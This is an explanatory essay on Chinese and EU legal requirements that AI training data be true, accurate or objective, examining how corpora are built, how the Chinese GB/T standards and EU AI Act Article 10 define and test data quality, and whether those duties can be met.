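# Legal Mandates for Truthful or Objective Training Data, and Whether They Can Be Met

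## What would it mean for training data to be true or objective?

Training data is the text, images and other material from which an artificial intelligence system learns. China, the European Union and the United States now have rules that require this material to be true, accurate, objective or free of errors, or that require the finished systems to be truthful and neutral. The rules differ considerably in wording and force. A word like "accurate" has a clear meaning in a land register, where each entry describes one plot and a surveyor can check it. The text used to train a chatbot is much less orderly, and what the legal terms could mean for it depends on how developers build these systems.

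### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that continues text. In pre-training, its developers split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run them through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, many facts and the styles of many kinds of writing. Pre-training rewards accurate prediction of the text whether or not the text is true, so a page with the wrong boiling point for ethanol trains the model in the same way as a page with the right one.

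Fine-tuning comes after pre-training and uses much smaller, chosen data. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of the process for its own models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a short stage on long documents. The team then trained the model on example answers, next on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Building the base model, before any of this tuning, took over 90% of the computing power. The later stages shape how the model behaves towards a user. Anthropic, for instance, says they align the behaviour of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a "constitution", the company's statement of how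 its models should act.

Commercial developers disclose less about their data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of automatically copied web pages), the company's own crawler, partners' archives, users' conversations, text generated by other models and examples written by professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same size range and states that its crawled material may include "most forms of publicly available online data". Neither document gives the proportion of each kind of text, so the best evidence on composition comes from open collections.

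### What a web-scale corpus contains

Ordinary web pages make up most of the training data. In the Olmo 3 mix, web pages from Common Crawl supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

To find out what those web pages are, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, had a large language model sort a sample into 24 formats. They then trained a small classifier to copy its judgements and ran the classifier over a cleaned corpus drawn from Common Crawl. Personal blogs made up the largest share. Knowledge articles, the only format whose definition mentions an objective and neutral style, made up 3.6%. The table shows some of the percentages and the effect of two "quality" filters that developers use to select pages.

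| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
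| User review | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

These "quality" filters measure traits other than truth. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational a page is, and it quadruples the share of knowledge articles. DCLM-fasttext prefers pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of chatbot conversations. It nearly triples the share of fiction, poems and lyrics and cuts news by more than half. The Olmo 3 team also used a DCLM-type filter. Before that, they removed spam, adult sites, duplicates, pages in other languages and pages of unusual length or full of symbols, also without checking statements against the facts.

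The 24 formats also have no category for satire, so a spoof news report is presumably classed as news or creative writing. The shares depend on how the categories are defined. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) uses a different scheme and classes only 5.4% of its English text as opinion, although blogs full of opinion are the largest class in the table above. Storytelling extends well beyond fiction. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) finds that personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections, like creative writing, score high on telling events from someone's point of view.

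Much of the text in training data is old. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured which monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles each model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet they predicted versions from 2019 best. New web crawls contain many old copies of the same articles, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

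A growing share of web text comes from language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked. Such text can be correct, but it can also carry one model's mistakes into a later model's training data.

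The kind of text available varies by language. News is the largest genre in every South Slavic web that *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) examines, while forums make up 10–13% of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian webs and less of some others. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) finds the Bible and Jehovah's Witness publications used as data in at least twelve of the papers it covers. A demand for true data means something rather different where the available text is largely scripture.

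### Four documents and the word "true"

Suppose a hypothetical corpus contains four documents: a novel in which a harbour town burns down in 1911, a municipal web page from 2015 that gives a real town's population as 48,200, a film review that calls the second half tedious, and a forum post denying that a well-documented massacre took place.

The fire in the novel is not an error, because the novelist is not making a claim about a real town, but the same sentence would be an error in an encyclopedia. The population figure was correct when the municipality published it and stays correct if its date is attached, though it is probably wrong as an answer to someone asking in 2026. The review contains a judgement that nobody can verify and perhaps a running time, which is easy to check. Only the forum post is simply false, but a developer who wants a model to recognise the denial and respond to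 it has some reason to keep the post. A historian's rebuttal may also quote the post word for word, so an accurate document can contain the false sentence.

Limiting training data to dated, checkable statements would remove opinion writing, which is useful for training. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, each on a single type of English web text, and compared them on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. The model trained on opinion, a class that includes reviews and sermons, came fourth out of twelve. The one trained on news did noticeably worse, and a model trained on the unfiltered mixture beat all twelve. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the tests measured general ability rather than truthfulness.

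### Four readings of the legal words

Most literally, training data is true if every statement in it is correct. *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), discusses this sense using the international standard ISO 25012, which defines accuracy as the degree to which data correctly represent the true value of an attribute, concept or event in a specific context of use. That definition fits a salary table well, with one person and one number per row, but it fits web prose badly, because somebody first has to decide which sentences assert anything, about what, and as of which date.

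A regulator might instead mean that each source must be reliable, which would allow data from a statistical office but exclude posts from a conspiracy forum. The ISO standard lists credibility separately from accuracy, and a credible source can still be inaccurate, as when the municipality in the example supplies an outdated figure. Judging sources is much less work than checking each statement, since one decision about a website covers all its pages, but it lets whoever draws up the list of sources decide what counts as true.

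"Objective" often suggests that a collection as a whole represents people or views fairly. The AEPD note gives an example of eight salary records, seven of them for men. Even if every record is correct, the set is unfit for decisions about both sexes. The example makes fairness look more settled than it is. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes a sample that mirrors a population from one that covers the whole range of cases, and uses US census data to show that the two have opposing qualities. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a similar divide between a proportionate match and equal representation of groups. Suppose 4% of a country's people deny the massacre. Denial would make up about 4% of the text on the subject in a proportionate corpus, half in a corpus that gives each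 side equal room, and none in a corpus of correct statements.

Fairness and correctness can conflict even in a simple table. A developer may fill gaps in a set of salaries with the average, which makes the set more complete but adds values that the Spanish authority calls "formally false and inaccurate". In another of its examples, the credit scores of everyone in one postcode are raised by 0.2 to remove a bias. The authority distinguishes fitness for a purpose from truth, and accepts such changes where the data then suit their purpose and nobody is harmed by a distorted record.

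The remaining reading concerns labels, the tags that people or programs attach to data. The law firm Baker Botts noted that the June 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act expressly counted labels as part of the data. Developers can check labels more easily than the web at large because they commission the labels themselves, but they still need something to check them against. The classifier that Wettig and colleagues used matched a large model's choice on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format, counting only pages on which the large model was confident. The large model's own answer changed on 2–3% of those pages when the researchers reshuffled the order of the options and examples. In fine-tuning, many labels record which of two answers a rater preferred, and on a question of taste no fact determines which preference is correct. A label can also be accurate when the text it describes is false,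 as "denial of a historical event" is for the forum post.

### Duties on data and duties on output

Legislators regulate data because they expect its faults to reappear in what the system produces. Recital 67 of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, says that historical data can carry bias, that results can reflect it, and that existing discrimination can grow when those results feed into later data. Factual errors can reappear in the same way. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports that models repeat outdated medical conclusions, and finds old research reviews both in the academic part of an open training corpus and scattered across ordinary websites. It hypothesizes that frequent repetition fixes the old conclusions more firmly.

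A data duty is a legal requirement on what goes into training, while an output duty applies to what the finished system says. Under a data duty, the developer might have to delete the 2015 population page or attach a date to it. Under an output duty, the page could stay if the chatbot gives the current figure when a user asks, perhaps by looking it up. A developer can meet one duty and breach the other, so the Spanish authority wants metrics for results as well as for inputs.

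Rules of both kinds also differ in how much error they allow. Under the article of the UNIDROIT Principles (model rules for international commercial contracts) quoted in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a party that owes a specific result must achieve it, while a party that owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. Applied to training data, a result standard would make a single false figure a breach, however careful the developer was, while an effort standard would require suitable measures and allow errors that remained despite them. The phrase "to the best extent possible" in recital 67 suggests an effort standard.

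Where a contract leaves the matter open, the Principles, also reproduced in UNILEX, list several factors to consider: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. These factors apply to statutes only by analogy, but risk carries over easily. The less a careful developer can count on achieving error-free data, the stronger the case for reading an unclear data duty as one of effort. How much a developer can count on this depends on which of the four readings applies, since correctly labeling a few thousand examples is a much smaller task than ensuring that every statement in every blog post is correct.

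## What does China require of training data?

China proposed a result standard for training data in April 2023 and adopted an effort standard three months later. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released the proposal as a draft for public comment. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an English translation of that draft. The draft would have required providers to ensure that both training data and generated content were true and accurate, according to *Full steam ahead* (2023), a comparison of the draft with the final text by the law firm Slaughter and May.

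### "Effective measures"

Seven Chinese central government departments issued the final version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Article 7 requires providers to "employ effective measures" to raise the quality of training data and increase its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Slaughter and May describe this as a process-based standard and read it as part of a wider shift towards encouraging innovation. The departments also dropped the draft's strict time limits for correcting or retraining a model.

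The duty is weaker than others in the same article. Article 7 requires providers outright to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property, but it requires them only to increase the truth of their data, with no starting point or target. A company that deleted one site of invented news would have done that, though an inspector would presumably expect more. The Interim Measures define generative AI technology, its providers and its users, but none of the four qualities. The qualities can also conflict. Adding ten million personal blogs makes a corpus more diverse but probably less accurate.

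Article 4 sets a firmer duty, requiring anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values. These are the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as "fake and harmful information". The ban on content that harms the nation's image is unconditional and can apply to true statements. For the accuracy of what a model generates, the article requires only effective measures, which is a duty of effort.

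These rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A university that trains a model for research, or a company that uses one internally, falls outside them. A corpus used in a laboratory therefore becomes subject to the data requirements only when someone builds a public chatbot on it. If a foreign service reaches the mainland public without meeting the rules, Article 20 lets the regulator call for "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking it.

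### A recommended standard that supports filing

The Interim Measures include no method for measuring any of this. National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a first method in February 2024 in a technical document numbered TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a full national standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, and has been in effect since 1 November 2025. State bodies, universities and companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek drafted it, so some of the companies that have to pass the tests also helped to write them.

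The letters GB/T mark a formally recommended standard, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in an online register of AI laws, lists GB/T 45654 as one. In practice the standard is hard to ignore because of the filing procedure. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the regulator. The 2024 document told providers to test themselves against that document's requirements when filing and to submit the report. According to its introduction, GB/T 45654 is mainly aimed at the same group of services, and filing is one of its uses. A company could in theory demonstrate safety some other way, but it would have to persuade the regulator without using the regulator's own standard.

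### From the source to the training run

Before collecting data from a source, a provider must take a random sample and estimate how much "illegal and unhealthy information" it contains. If the estimate is above 5%, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider samples again after collection, and may not train on a source that exceeds 5%. People, keyword searches or classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) can check the samples. GB/T 45654 sets no minimum sample size. An outside assessor reviews at least 10% of the provider's sampling records, but does not have to sample the source again.

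The limit's effect depends heavily on what counts as one source, which under the standard can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of pages from 1,000 websites, and 50 of the sites consist entirely of prohibited material. The dataset passes if it is tested as one source, because exactly 5% of it is prohibited and only a share above 5% disqualifies a source. If each domain is tested separately, the 50 sites fail and the other 950 pass. The standard partly closes this gap for datasets that are only lists of links. The provider must treat the linked pages as data it collected itself, so the test presumably applies to each site.

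A companion standard makes small sources difficult to use. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025) requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and treats all text in one language as a type. Read literally, that allows at most 100 sources per language. In a mix like Olmo 3's, Wikipedia would be far too small to count as its own source. A corpus drawn from millions of domains can comply only if the provider counts in much larger units, such as a whole crawl, and the 5% limit screens out the least when units are that large. The 2024 draft of this standard called for several sources per type but had no 1% floor.

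The provider then filters all the data, not just a sample. For this it needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update weekly. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and security risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. A keyword search can find every page that mentions a massacre, but it will treat a denial and a historian's rebuttal in much the same way. Classifiers trained on examples of both can do better.

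The 2024 document required providers to "thoroughly filter out all" illegal and unhealthy information. GB/T 45654 requires them to filter all data but allows some of what the filters miss. Its chapter on training data also drops a ban on using information that is blocked under China's cybersecurity laws and policies. The ban could have covered any foreign website blocked by the country's firewall, including a good deal of ordinary reference material. Data from such sites must still pass the 5% test and the filters.

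Providers must also draw on several sources for every language and every type of data. If they use foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard gives no ratio, and an assessor checks only that the proportion within a batch of training data is reasonable. The translators of GB/T 45654 point out that the Chinese word for "foreign" means outside the mainland's borders, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The rule concerns where a text comes from and does not directly address accuracy. Encyclopedias from Taipei and Beijing will agree on the boiling point of ethanol but disagree about the status of Taiwan, so the mix affects which account of Taiwan's status appears more often in the training data.

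The filtered data must then pass two tests. For each kind of data (text, images, audio or video), people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 bad items. Software checks at least 10% of the total, and at least 98% of those items must be clean. The standard's term for the share of clean items is the "qualified rate."

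### What the tests count as a fault

"Illegal and unhealthy information" is an older category from China's rules on online content. The 2024 document traces it to a regulation that lists eleven illegal and nine unhealthy types. For training data, both that document and its successor, GB/T 45654, define the term as referring mainly to 29 risks in an appendix. The GB/T 45654 appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, and the 29 are those in the first four.

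| Group | Risks | Examples | Among the 29? | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion; harming the national image; false and harmful information | Yes | 50 |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age | Yes | 50 |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets | Yes | 20 |
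| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invasion of privacy | Yes | 20 |
| A.5 Failing the needs of specific services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy; unhelpful content | No | 20 |

Only one of the 29 risks is expressly about falsehood, and it also requires harm, so a corpus of harmless errors, such as most wrong boiling points, would pass the 5% test. Several of the other risks usually involve true information, such as leaked trade secrets or published medical records, so a corpus of accurate reports on official corruption might well fail.

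Of the four documents in the earlier example, the novel, the outdated population figure and the film review pass easily. Whether the forum post passes depends on which massacre it denies. Denying that Japanese troops killed civilians in Nanjing in 1937 would almost certainly count as prohibited content. But an accurate account of the killings in Beijing in June 1989 would very probably be prohibited too, under the headings of national image or social stability. The draft of the companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), lists the same 29 risks. In its introduction to that draft, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, similarly writes that safety in this context includes preventing disinformation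 but also "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule".

Group A.5 includes plain inaccuracy, described as content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The group's heading limits it to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. "Grossly" excludes small mistakes, so a population figure eleven years out of date probably does not qualify. Scientific knowledge is meant to follow the evidence, but mainstream perception (the Chinese phrase could also mean "mainstream understanding") depends on agreement, so a widespread misconception passes and a correct new finding may fail until most people accept it. The standard does not specify whether the mainstream consists of specialists, the general public or the state media. This hardly matters for chemistry, but it may determine whether a claim about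 modern Chinese history counts as accurate.

Leaving inaccuracy out of the 5% limit is reasonable. So much web text is outdated, invented or a matter of taste that providers might lose most of it if they had to drop every source with more than 5% inaccurate pages. The drafters may simply have chosen a test that companies could run. But a company can report a qualified rate of 98% for its training data without checking any ordinary facts, and a reader who knows only Article 7 could easily mistake that figure for a measure of truth.

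It is unclear whether gross inaccuracy counts against any of the 4,000 items checked manually. The 2024 document defined a sample's qualified rate as the share of items free of all 31 risks. GB/T 45654 repeats that definition only for model output, and its clause on filtering training data mentions only illegal and unhealthy information.

At least 90% of the finished model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updates it at least monthly, and draws at least 1,000 of them for each test. Only 20 of the questions in the bank have to test for gross inaccuracy, which is 1% of a bank of minimum size. A grossly wrong answer to any other question should also count as a failure, but most of the required questions are meant to provoke political, discriminatory or unlawful content, so they are a poor measure of how often a chatbot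 gets a date or a drug dose wrong.

A separate clause of GB/T 45654 deals with accuracy more directly, requiring providers to use technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to scientific knowledge and mainstream perception. An assessor checks the technical documents for evidence that such measures exist. There is no required error rate, so for ordinary accuracy the output duty, like the data duty in Article 7, requires effort rather than a particular result.

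A provider cannot avoid difficult topics by making its model refuse them all. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it should refuse, but at most 5% of those in a second bank that it should answer. The second bank must include questions on China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to answer questions about Chinese history, and its answers must be free of the 31 risks.

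### Accuracy in labels and fine-tuning data

The demand for accuracy is more concrete for annotation, which includes labeling data and writing the example answers that providers use in fine-tuning. Under GB/T 45654, the instructions for annotators who teach a model to perform tasks must enable them to produce data with "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". These are the same four qualities as in Article 7, because "authenticity" and "truth" both translate the Chinese word *zhenshixing*. An assessor checks that the instructions contain specific rules on each quality.

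People must also spot-check every batch of this annotation work. If they find inaccurate content, the annotators must redo the batch. If they find illegal and unhealthy information, the provider must discard the batch.

A further standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025), covers annotation in detail. It defines accuracy as the correctness of an answer's factual statements, including those on geography, historical events and science. It lists being up to date as a separate quality that answers should have. When annotators disagree, an "arbitrator" makes and records the final decision. All annotation staff must pass an examination on law, the annotation rules, the software, safety risks and data security. The examination need not test knowledge of history or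 medicine, although providers may add it.

The standard illustrates inaccuracy with a question about how to build a perpetual-motion machine. The good answer explains that the laws of thermodynamics make one impossible, while the bad answer lists design steps. A note classifies the bad answer under A.5, as contrary to scientific knowledge or mainstream perception. This is an easy case because scientific knowledge and mainstream perception agree, so hardly any annotator would need an arbitrator.

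GB/T 45652 contains more checks on facts, most of them for fine-tuning data. Providers must look for "wrong knowledge" in that data. In specialist fields, they must also identify and deal with erroneous, misleading, invented or altered content, and are advised to use data certified by a recognised authority. If they fine-tune on text from another model, they need a procedure for catching hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements presented as fact. Assessors mostly check records of these reviews, for instance by sampling at least 10% of the collection records and checking that each contains a conclusion about wrong knowledge.

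Companies can plausibly meet these demanding duties for small, commissioned fine-tuning sets. The chapter on pre-training has no equivalent duties. The hallucination check, for example, applies only to fine-tuning, although web crawls for pre-training also collect machine-written pages, which are now common and usually unlabeled.

The one exception, which was not in the 2024 draft, is a requirement in the final version of GB/T 45652 that providers carry out a "truthfulness assessment" of all their pre-training and fine-tuning data. This is the closest any of the Chinese standards comes to a direct test of truth in a web-scale corpus, but it is a single line long and prescribes no method, sample or threshold. The assessor inspects design documents, logs and equipment to confirm that an assessment took place. As written, the clause would be satisfied even if a provider estimated that a third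 of its corpus was false and trained on it anyway.

The word for "truthfulness" in this clause is again *zhenshixing*, which can also mean that something is genuine. On that reading, the provider would have to confirm that the data is genuine, for example that a page came from the stated website and that nobody forged or altered it. This is much easier to check than whether the page is right, and it fits a cybersecurity standard. But the standard covers data poisoning (planting material to change a model's behaviour) in a separate clause, which slightly weakens the case for the narrower reading. The poisoning check is optional, whereas a provider that skips the truthfulness assessment fails the evaluation.

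### Companion services and the values of a dataset

China's rules for AI companions apply political values to the training data itself. The draft of 27 December 2025 required providers to use data sets that "conform to the core socialist values and embody the excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Geopolitechs' commentary on the draft, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, called turning this requirement into concrete compliance steps a major challenge. The government adopted the final text on 10 April 2026. Five departments issued it jointly, and it took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026).

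The final rules drop the reference to traditional culture, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026). Article 11 now requires that training data have lawful sources and comply with the law and with "the requirements of the core socialist values". The final rules are also narrower in scope, covering services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or care. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education where these involve no such interaction.

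Article 11 calls for more transparent, reliable and diverse data, protection against poisoning and tampering, and a safety assessment of synthetic data (data generated by software). It does not mention truth, accuracy or objectivity. Providers of companion services must still try to make their training data truthful, because the training-data duties of the 2023 rules also apply to them, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes.

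The requirement that data comply with the values is worded as a result the provider must achieve. If it means that the data must express those values, it makes little sense for most of the text such a service learns from. An AI companion needs examples of people talking about loneliness, illness or a bad day at work, which have little to do with patriotism or the rule of law. The workable reading is that data complies if it contains nothing that violates the values, and group A.1 of GB/T 45654 already lists violations.

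That reading still leaves a mismatch between the two texts. The standard lets a provider use a source in which up to 5% of the material is illegal or unhealthy, provided that it filters the data and enough of the remainder is clean, while Article 11 allows no margin. But Article 11 also tells providers to clean and label their data "in accordance with relevant state provisions", which probably include the standards and their tolerances. Provincial regulators are likely to face the question first, because providers must send them a security assessment that covers the handling of training data when they launch a companion service, and again when it passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

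## What does the European Union require of training data?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a higher goal for training data than China's rules do, but for far fewer systems. Article 10 requires the data to be as free of errors as possible. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, education or credit, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. Developers of these systems have until at least December 2027 to comply. Developers of general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots, have no such duty under the Act. However, an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already requires personal data to be accurate, and it covers chatbot makers too.

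### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021. Article 10 of the proposal required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", with no allowance for errors that nobody could have found. The proposed fines for breaching it were up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for prohibited uses of AI.

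Critics objected that no developer could comply. *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a June 2022 workshop paper by Liza, quotes Fiazza as saying that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Fiazza was writing about medical robots, whose training data would have to account for rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases. Ebers and colleagues thought the rule was impossible to enforce in practice, partly because it demanded error-free data.

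Liza added two technical arguments. The first is that nobody can certify a data set as complete, because nobody can calculate in advance how much data a neural network needs to perform well on new cases. The second is that much training data has no human labels, so it is unclear what would count as an error. The first argument seems to set too high a standard for a legal rule, since a regulator doesn't need a theory of how neural networks learn to notice that a set of X-rays includes none of children. The second is harder to answer, and the final Act still does not define "error".

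The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each softened the text in a different way.

| Version | Representative? | Free of errors? | Complete? | Tied to the intended purpose in the article? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Council, December 2022 | Yes | To the best extent possible | To the best extent possible | No |
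| Parliament, June 2023 | Sufficiently | "Appropriately vetted for errors" | As complete as possible | Yes |
| Final text, 2024 | Sufficiently | To the best extent possible | To the best extent possible | Yes |

Parliament's wording would have required developers to vet their data for errors, so a developer who did this properly would have complied even if errors remained. The final text keeps error-free data as the target and requires developers to come as close to it as possible. Labels, which Parliament's draft expressly included, now appear only in recital 67. The recitals are the Act's explanatory introduction, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties of its own.

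"To the best extent possible" qualifies only the requirements that data be free of errors and complete. The relevance requirement is unqualified, and data must be "sufficiently" representative, with no number given for what is sufficient. "To the best extent possible" is stricter than it may look, because it refers to what is possible and does not mention cost. A court would probably still require only proportionate effort, since a developer could make almost any data set a little cleaner with another year of work. Recital 67 makes one explicit allowance, which is that the requirement should not prevent developers from using privacy-preserving techniques, some of which add small random errors to the data.

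The European Commission's web page *Article 10* gives the amended legal text, but the short, non-binding summary above it omits the qualifier. The summary states that high-risk systems must use data sets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". A company that relied on it would mistake the 2021 proposal's requirement for the law.

### A hiring system with wrong labels

Article 10 also requires data governance, meaning procedures for choosing, preparing and checking data. These must cover design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation such as labeling, cleaning and updating. The developer must state what the data is supposed to measure, assess whether enough suitable data exists, examine it for harmful biases and reduce them, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The rules apply to training data, to the validation data used to adjust the system, and to the testing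 data used to measure how well it works. For a high-risk system that does not learn from data, they apply only to the testing data.

Suppose a retailer wants a system that ranks job applicants. It has 20,000 past applications, each labeled "suitable" or "unsuitable" according to whether a manager invited the applicant to an interview. A clerk recorded everyone who withdrew as a rejection. The developer checks 400 randomly chosen files against the correspondence and finds 12 withdrawals, which suggests that about 600 labels in the whole set are wrong.

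Those labels are errors under any interpretation. Where the applicants' emails survive, the developer can search them for withdrawals with software, so correcting only the 12 cases in the sample would hardly be the best possible effort. Where the emails are gone, the developer can delete the doubtful records, but that makes the data less complete. Article 10 sets no priority between removing errors and keeping the data complete.

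Suppose one manager routinely turned down qualified people over 55. The labels for those applicants correctly record the manager's decisions but are wrong about whether the applicants were qualified. Whether they count as errors depends on what the developer has declared that the labels measure. If the developer declared that they measure past decisions, they would not count as errors, but their relevance to a system meant to find suitable staff would be doubtful. Either way, the developer must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment.

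The data may be incomplete because fields for qualifications are blank, and these are easy to count and often possible to fill. But the retailer also doesn't know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and cleaning the data won't supply that information. The developer has to identify this gap and consider how to address it, perhaps by asking independent assessors to rate a sample of the rejected files.

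The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the retailer will use the system. If all 20,000 applications came from city shops and the system will rank applicants for rural warehouses, the developer probably needs further data, which it may combine with the original set. A proportionate sample may still be too small for some groups. If 0.2% of applicants use a wheelchair, a proportionate sample of 20,000 contains about 40 of them, which is too few to estimate reliably how often the system misjudges them. The requirement could reasonably call for extra records from such groups, although the set would then no longer mirror the applicants as a whole.

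### Sensitive data as a means of finding bias

To compare results for disabled and non-disabled applicants, the developer has to know who is disabled. Health is one of the GDPR's "special categories" of personal data, which also include ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. Companies generally may not process such data without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can test for the manager's age bias under the ordinary rules. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) treats the problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

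Article 10(5) of the original AI Act dealt with the clash by allowing providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market) to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The permission now also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and providers of other AI systems and models. The developer of a chatbot could therefore use data on ethnic origin to test whether its model treats groups differently.

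artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives the conditions. The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job. The developer must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected or its retention period ends, and record why it was needed. The Commission had proposed a looser test, but Parliament and Council restored strict necessity, according to the law firm Cooley. For the organisations that Article 4a newly covers, it creates no duty to look for bias at all.

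### Why the same words do not fit a chatbot

Every part of the hiring example depended on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use. That purpose, ranking shop applicants, determines which facts matter, which are missing and whom the data should represent. By contrast, people can use the same chatbot to ask for a short story, a drug dose and the population of a town.

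The novel about the harbour fire would be good data for writing the short story, but the 2015 population page would be bad data for answering the question about the town. If the provider declares the purpose as "general assistance", nearly any text is relevant and no collection could be complete. The people "in relation to whom" the system will operate are then nearly everyone who might use it or appear in an answer.

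A provider could divide the chatbot's work into tasks and apply Article 10 to each. That works reasonably well for testing data and much fine-tuning data, where developers prepare separate sets for medicine, law or programming. It does not work for pre-training data, because the same pages serve all the tasks.

Liza's problem with the word "error" is also worse in pre-training. In the hiring data, a developer can find a wrong label by comparing it with the applicant's file. The nearest thing to a label in pre-training is the next token, which is correct by definition because it is whatever token comes next in the text, even in the forum post that denies a massacre.

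### Who has to comply, and when

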